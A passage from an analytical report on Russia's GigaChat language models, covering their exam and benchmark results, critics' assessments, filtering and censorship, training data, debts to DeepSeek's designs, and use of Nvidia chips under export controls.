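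HSE said its experts worked independently of Sber's engineers, but the trial was a joint project and a Sber vice-president announced the result. The questions came from a public website. The team checked that they were not in GigaChat's training data, but an outsider could not do that check. GigaChat did better than the average candidate in one subject, and no other model took the exam for comparison.

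HSE's larger study, *The Evaluation of GenAI Capabilities to Implement Professional Tasks* (Kouzminov and Kruchinskaia, 2024), compares GigaChat with a foreign rival, using 13,225 questions in economics, law and education. Academics wrote the questions, other specialists checked them, and HSE kept them private. Each question had a difficulty level and tested whether the model could remember, understand or apply a piece of theory.

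GigaChat Pro answered 38 per cent of the questions correctly, and GPT-4 46 per cent. When the models reasoned step by step first, they scored 34 and 45 per cent. Among newer models given the same test, GigaChat MAX scored 49 per cent and a model that the paper calls "GPT-4o1" scored 51, though these results received less statistical analysis. The name "GPT-4o1" could mean GPT-4o or the much stronger reasoning model o1.

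GigaChat thus narrowed the gap from eight points to two. Kouzminov and Kruchinskaia generously write that GPT-4 was no serious competition for GigaChat Pro, although GPT-4 had clearly won. Their main conclusion is that both models failed almost as often on easy questions as on hard ones, whereas professionals fail mostly on hard ones, so a user could not tell which of the models' answers to check. GigaChat Pro correctly answered only 44.8 per cent of the easiest questions, which tested recall, and 33.7 per cent of the hardest, which tested applying theory. Kouzminov and Kruchinskaia thank staff of SberDevices, a Sber company, for the opportunity to run the experiment, including Fyodor Minkin, who led the GigaChat paper.

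Skoltech, a technical university in Moscow, held a more demanding exam in 2026. Its professors wrote 500 new questions on nine areas of computer science, and GigaChat answered 76.9 per cent correctly. Eight examiners then set it theory questions and practical problems, asked it to explain its answers, and gave it 7 out of 10. Skoltech's *GigaChat passed a knowledge test in mathematics and computer science* (2026) calls this enough to compete with a master's graduate. The new questions and follow-up discussion make the exam hard to pass from memory, so it is better evidence of knowledge than the school exam, but it still includes no foreign model for comparison.

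### What the critics said

In 2024 outsiders mostly put GigaChat at the level of GPT-3.5. The Moscow Times' *Embarrassingly for the Kremlin, Russian AI Isn't Good Enough* (2024) based that view partly on an inference from a ranking in which models from two Chinese start-ups, 01.AI and Zhipu AI, ranked above GPT-3.5 in Russian.

Ben Dubow made the sharpest criticism of GigaChat MAX in *Russian AI Struggles in Its Own Language* (2025). The model scored 80 per cent on MMLU, but Dubow wrote that American models had reached that score more than a year earlier and that the gap was growing. He added that Russian models also lagged in Russian, and that Sber avoided comparison with the best models by measuring GigaChat against open ones such as Meta's LLaMA and Google's Gemma.

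Dubow gets several details wrong. He calls MMLU a mathematics benchmark, but it covers 57 subjects, including law, medicine and history. He says GigaChat MAX has 20 billion parameters and a context window of 131,000 tokens, but *GigaChat Family* gives those figures for the small open model. He seems to have mistaken Sber's description of that model for a description of the flagship. He also reads the remark that GigaChat might overtake Gemma 2-9B after more training as an admission of weakness, but this remark, too, makes more sense if it is about a small model.

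His point about MMLU still holds despite these mistakes. OpenAI reported 86.4 per cent for GPT-4 in March 2023, and GigaChat 2 MAX reached 86 per cent in English two years later. That lag is much longer than the six to nine months Sber's managers were quoting, although by then MMLU was too easy to show differences between the best models.

In March 2025, a week before GigaChat 2 came out, Business Insider quoted the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik calling GigaChat MAX "unremarkable". CSET's *While the US and China compete for AI dominance* (2025), a notice from a Georgetown University research centre whose work Business Insider cited, lists a lack of innovation, a weak private sector and the war among the causes of the model's weakness. According to the summary in Best of AI's *While the US and China compete for AI dominance* (2025), GigaChat MAX ranked low on the Russian-language LLM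 Arena and did not appear in English rankings. In an arena, users put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Users vote partly on style, but developers cannot prepare for the questions, and Sber did not choose the judges. GigaChat's low ranking is hard to reconcile with its first place on MERA days later, even allowing for the new version.

Later versions address some of these criticisms. GigaChat 4 can take in a million tokens and reason before it answers, an ability that the GigaChat team admitted its models lacked in 2025. Anyone with the hardware can now test the flagship without going through Sber. But Sber still compares its models only with open ones, which was one of Dubow's complaints.

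Censorship was another complaint. Mironenko wrote in *How Russia is losing the AI race* that Sber's filter was so strict that the chatbot was "simply unusable". Filtering may also have affected GigaChat's MERA results. In a task on recognising hateful statements, GigaChat 2 MAX scored 0 on those about LGBT people and 0.162 on those about nationalities, while GigaChat 3.1 Ultra scored 0.941 and 0.892. Sber ran the older model through its business interface, which includes a filter, and a filter that refuses to answer would produce such low scores.

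Because the weights are open, outsiders could also test the model. In a forum post, *iva's Shortform*, iva asked the GigaChat 3 preview 21 politically sensitive questions, such as who started the war in Ukraine. It refused three in Russian and two in English, and three of its Russian-language answers had a pro-Russian slant. The Chinese model Qwen, asked questions sensitive in China, slanted 19 of 21 answers towards the Communist Party. The test had few questions, and another AI model, Claude, wrote them and judged the answers, but the GigaChat weights themselves seem much less restricted than the chatbot Mironenko described.

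## In what sense is GigaChat sovereign Russian AI?

GigaChat is sovereign in the sense that Sber trains it itself and can run it without any foreign company's permission. But its design draws heavily on China's DeepSeek, and the hardware set-ups Sber has published use Nvidia chips, which the United States bars companies from exporting to Russia.

### Who calls it sovereign, and why

On 5 November 2026, three weeks before GigaChat 4 came out, Vladimir Putin told a video meeting of the government that Sber was "certainly one of our leaders" in developing and using sovereign AI platforms, ПРАЙМ reported. The agency's editors shortened this to "leader" in the headline, which is a stronger claim because it excludes Yandex.

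The agency added that GigaChat had helped process the questions Russians sent to Putin in 2024 and 2025, sorting them by topic and priority. Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, hoped that from 2026 AI could also forward them to the right ministry. Such messages can contain names, addresses and complaints about officials, so the Kremlin has an obvious reason to keep them off an American company's servers.

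At AI Journey in November 2023, Putin complained that some Western models were biased and ignored Russian culture, and he called a foreign monopoly dangerous. At the same event on 19 November 2025, the day Sber released GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview, he said that Russia could not accept critical dependence on foreign systems, and that both its technology and its values were at stake.

Sber's managers tend to be more practical. Alexander Vedyakhin told Reuters that month that Russia needed two or three original models, not retrained foreign ones, for public services, health care and education. His reason was that nobody may load confidential information into a foreign model.

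Gref has argued more from economics and status. Kiselev recalls that in 2016 Gref presented digital business as a way for Russia to stop relying on oil and gas. In June 2026, Gref counted Russia in the "club" of five leading AI countries, partly because it has national models. In its announcement of the GigaChat 3 preview, carried by Mid-East.Info, Sber wrote of "true technological sovereignty" and of AI that "belongs to the entire nation".

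These arguments require different degrees of independence. OpenAI does not officially offer ChatGPT in Russia, and sanctions could cut off other foreign services. Any model running on Russian servers would solve that problem and keep confidential data in the country, whoever designed it. Addressing Putin's worry about values requires control over what a model learns or how it answers. The hardest part by far would be securing Russia's own supply of chips, which it would need to keep developing models for years without foreign help.

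### Trained from scratch, mostly on English

A language model computes

*y* = *f*(*x*; *θ*),

where *x* is the text so far, *y* is the prediction of what comes next, *f* is the model's design and *θ* stands for its weights. Training begins with some starting values *θ*₀ and improves them in small steps. "From scratch" means that *θ*₀ is random. A company that fine-tunes a foreign model starts from that model's finished weights instead, which saves most of the cost.

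*GigaChat 3 Ultra & Lightning*, salute-developers' release notes on GitHub, states that Sber's developers trained both models without starting from anyone else's weights. AI-Radar similarly reports that Sber used its own data and computing resources for GigaChat 3.1, and that the model is not a fine-tuned DeepSeek.

This is very probably true. GigaChat 3 has 702 billion parameters and DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion, so Sber could not simply have loaded DeepSeek's weights into GigaChat. Outsiders can check the later models more directly, because Sber also publishes snapshots taken during training. An early snapshot of a model that started from random numbers should be close to useless, while one that started as DeepSeek would already write well.

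Sber is less careful in its written record. According to *GigaChat Family*, the small open model of 2025 was trained on 9.5 trillion tokens in 8,000 steps of about 16 million tokens each. That many steps would cover only 0.13 trillion tokens, and 9.5 trillion would take more than 560,000 steps. The step count is probably a mistake, but it appears in the team's main public account of how it trains a model.

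The same paper breaks down the web text by language:

| Language | Share of web text | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English | 63.76% | 2.8 trillion |
| Russian | 26.49% | 1.2 trillion |
| Portuguese | 7.80% | 340 billion |
| Arabic | 1.90% | 84 billion |
| Kazakh and Uzbek together | under 0.06% | under 3 billion |

The model also learned from books, articles and program code. If training drew on the languages in these proportions, Russian web pages supplied about 18 per cent of all its training text, and Russian books would add more. The team took the web pages from Common Crawl, an American non-profit's archive, and much of the code from StarCoder2, an international project.

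This is unsurprising, since English dominates the web and a model can use in Russian much of what it learns in English. But it weakens the argument from values, because a model that learns mostly from English pages also picks up their views. Russian influence is stronger in the later stage, when professional trainers write and grade sample dialogues, though that stage used only about 250,000 examples for the small model.

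Sber has not published how much of the larger models' training data is in each language. GigaChat 3 and 3.1 were also trained on synthetic text, but neither the release notes nor Sber's model card names the models that generated it. If foreign models generated much of it, GigaChat partly learned from them, even though Sber started training from random weights.

### The debt to DeepSeek

A developer can borrow another laboratory's design, code or weights. Using a published design means adopting the same *f*. Reusing code means running the program in which the other laboratory implemented *f*. Reusing weights means taking *θ*, the product of training. Sber has borrowed DeepSeek's designs and, for at least some models, its code, but nothing suggests that it took the weights.

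The small open model follows DeepSeek's design closely, and the GigaChat team credits DeepSeek's work on mixtures of experts. Like the 16-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek published in January 2024, it has 28 layers, 16 attention heads, 64 experts to choose from and two shared ones, with no experts in the first layer. Sber made its version larger, at 20 billion parameters, and built its own tokenizer.

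File names are evidence that GigaChat uses code from DeepSeek. Sber's page for the model on Hugging Face, ai-sage's *GigaChat-20B-A3B-instruct*, includes files called "modelling_deepseek.py" and "configuration_deepseek.py". A later small model, GigaChat 3.1 Lightning, also fits DeepSeek's software. RockTalk's *GigaChat3.1-10B-A1.8B — MLX 4-bit*, a version converted for Apple computers, lists the model's architecture as "DeepseekV3ForCausalLM". DeepSeek lets others reuse its code, so Sber broke no rule.

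Ben Dubow, who also criticized GigaChat's scores, wrote that GigaChat MAX was based on DeepSeek's code. Sber never published the code or weights of MAX, so he could be right, but the files belong to the small open model and do not prove his claim. He also attributed other features of that model to MAX.

In the large models, Sber has added techniques from elsewhere:

| Technique | What it does | Origin | Used in |
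|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-head latent attention | Compresses the record of earlier tokens | DeepSeek, 2024 | GigaChat 3, 3.1 and 3.5 |
| Multi-token prediction | Predicts several tokens at once | Meta, then DeepSeek, 2024 | GigaChat 3, 3.1 and 3.5 |
| Gated DeltaNet | Keeps a running summary of fixed size | Researchers at MIT and Nvidia, 2024 | GigaChat 3.5 and 4 |
| DeepSeek Sparse Attention | Picks out the relevant earlier passages | DeepSeek, 2025 | GigaChat 4 |

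As the table shows, GigaChat 4 uses two kinds of attention. By Faisal's count, three quarters of its layers use Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention, and the rest use DeepSeek Sparse Attention. Antipov reports that the model uses DeepSeek's method, while Sber's announcement on CNews describes the model's "own architecture" as using linear attention. Both are right, because they describe different layers. Sber invented neither technique. The English version of the announcement, ITWeb's *GigaChat 4, Kandinsky 6.5 and other AI initiatives* (2026), calls the architecture "proprietary", although Sber has given the design away.

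Sber can fairly claim the combination and the work of making it train. Even the ratio of three linear layers to one of the other kind appeared earlier in Qwen3-Next, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in September 2025. But large hybrids can become unstable in training, and Sber says in its model card for GigaChat 3.5 Ultra that it paired each feature that speeds the model up with one that steadies it. One of the steadying features multiplies each part of the signal by a factor 2*σ*(*z*), where *z* is a number the model learns to set and *σ* squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. At the start of training *z* is close to 0, which makes *σ*(*z*) about one half and the factor about 1, so the signal passes through almost unchanged until the model learns where to turn it down.

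Rebuilding and modifying DeepSeek's designs is real engineering, and borrowing published ideas is normal in AI. A Russian team that can do this has skills that a team renting ChatGPT would lack, but it still depends on other laboratories to keep publishing.

### Nvidia chips

The United States cut Russia off from advanced chips after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, stopped selling to Russia that March. In August, the US government told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips there. The H100 reached its first customers only that autumn, so Nvidia has never openly sold one in Russia.

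Sber uses H100s anyway. It listed 32 of them as the test hardware when it submitted GigaChat 3.1 Ultra to the MERA benchmark in March 2026, and it recommends the same chips for GigaChat 4. The 32 chips must either have come through resellers or be in a data centre abroad.

Sber has not disclosed which chips it used for training, but it almost certainly trained GigaChat 3.1 and 3.5 Ultra on Nvidia H100s or close relatives. The repost of its July announcement, *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra Publicly Released*, mentions special code in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, for training in the compact FP8 number format. The older A100 has no hardware for FP8. Immers.cloud adds that GigaChat 3.1 relied on DeepGEMM, a library that DeepSeek wrote for the H100 generation and later.

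It is possible to estimate how many it needed. A common rule puts the computation for training at

*C* ≈ 6*ND*,

where *N* is the number of parameters active for each token and *D* is the number of training tokens. With 41 billion active parameters and Sber's target of 20 trillion tokens, GigaChat 4 needed about 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek V3 needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ by the same rule, and DeepSeek reported 2.7 million chip-hours for it on H800s, a version of the H100 made for China. At the same efficiency, GigaChat 4 would have taken about 4 million chip-hours, or 2,000 chips running for 12 weeks.

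A bank of Sber's size could plausibly gather that many chips through intermediaries, which helps explain how it can train large models despite the controls. The estimate leaves out failed runs, the chips that serve users, and experiments, which is where Gref sees Russia's disadvantage.

The controls also hinder developing a model more than using one. A foreign company can cut off Russian access to its chatbot overnight, but chips already in Moscow keep working, so Sber could run GigaChat 4 for years on the hardware it has while finding it harder and harder to train a competitive successor. In May 2026, Gref hoped to run GigaChat on Chinese chips. These might ease the shortage, but Sber would have to rewrite its CUDA code and would then depend on China instead of Nvidia.

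Sber even uses American sites to distribute GigaChat, publishing the weights on Hugging Face and the technical report on GitHub. This is more of an embarrassment than a weakness, because if the sites removed the files, existing copies would still work and Sber could host the model itself.

### Who controls the answers

Sber has much firmer control over what GigaChat tells people. With the March 2026 MERA submission, Sber published the template it puts around each conversation before the model processes it. The template opens with a message from Sber that takes priority over anything a business customer or user writes, and Sber says nobody can cancel the message's conditions. One of them is to answer safely and "in accordance with the current legislation of the Russian Federation".

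Most companies want their chatbots to respect the law, but Russian law severely restricts speech. Since March 2022 it has punished "false information" about the armed forces with up to 15 years in prison, and prosecutors have used the law against people who contradicted the Defence Ministry's account of the war in Ukraine. In November 2023 the Supreme Court also banned what it called the international LGBT movement as extremist. A chatbot that strictly follows these rules cannot answer some ordinary questions frankly.

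Sber can restrict answers in other places besides the template. The hosted chatbot has a filter that can block a question regardless of what the model would have written. The user then gets a standard refusal, which says that a language model has no opinions of its own and that Sber has temporarily limited some topics to avoid misinterpretation. Training can also build refusals or a slant into the model's weights.

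Sber seems to apply most of its political control in the service around the model rather than in the weights. In iva's small test of the GigaChat 3 preview, described earlier, the model answered most of the political questions without refusing or taking Russia's side.

This matters for sovereignty because anyone who downloads GigaChat can delete Sber's message and run the model without the filter. The state can use its ownership of Sber to control the chatbot that most Russians use, but it has much less control over the copies that the permissive licence lets people run on their own servers. Sber's openness therefore works against Putin's aim of protecting Russian values, at least for users who have sixteen H100s.

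### Is a weaker model worth having?

Kiselev, the sceptic writing for Carnegie, considers GigaChat a niche product for the domestic market, mainly for the state sector. He thinks the underlying problem is weak property rights, courts that are not independent and a lack of political competition. He recalls that at a 2016 Sber forum panel on technology, which he helped to organise, Loren Graham, a historian of Russian science at MIT, told the Russians "You want the milk without the cow" and said they were good at inventing things but always failed to commercialise them.

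Kiselev's best evidence is the success of Russian talent abroad. Nebius, a Netherlands-based company set up by Yandex's founder, won a contract worth billions of dollars to supply Microsoft with computing power for AI. Kiselev argues that no company in Russia could have done so, because of sanctions and because no global corporation would let Russian state agencies access its clients' data. He also points to Iran, where sanctions helped local technology firms flourish in the 2010s until members of the elite seized them.

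The Iranian comparison fits GigaChat poorly because the Russian state already controls Sber and doesn't need to seize it. China is a bigger problem for the argument, because power there is also concentrated in a small circle, yet Chinese laboratories make the models Sber is trying to match. Bad institutions may well explain why Russia has no company like Nebius, but they don't by themselves prevent a country from making good models. Kiselev also gives no figures on who uses GigaChat.

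If he is right that the state is the main customer, that would be damning for a company trying to compete with OpenAI, but it matters less for sovereignty. Ministries, hospitals and banks take the greatest risk when they send their data abroad. A model that trails by six months and runs on their own machines may be more useful to them than a better one that they can't legally or safely use.

But this defence works equally well for Chinese models. Russians can download DeepSeek or Qwen, run them without an internet connection and keep them whatever the Chinese government later decides. Some Russian developers already adapt such models instead of training their own. In the GigaChat team's own tests from spring 2025, RuadaptQwen2.5-7B, a small Qwen model adapted to Russian, scored 0.536 on MERA, while Sber's small open model scored 0.512. On questions from the Russian school-leaving exam, however,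 Sber's model scored 0.325 and the adapted one 0.162.

So training from scratch may have given Sber a model better trained in Russian than others of its size, though not a better model overall, and at far greater expense. The stronger reason to pay for it is that new foreign models may stop being available. If Chinese laboratories stopped publishing their weights, a company that had only adapted them would be stuck with the last release, while Sber could train a successor as long as it could still get the chips.
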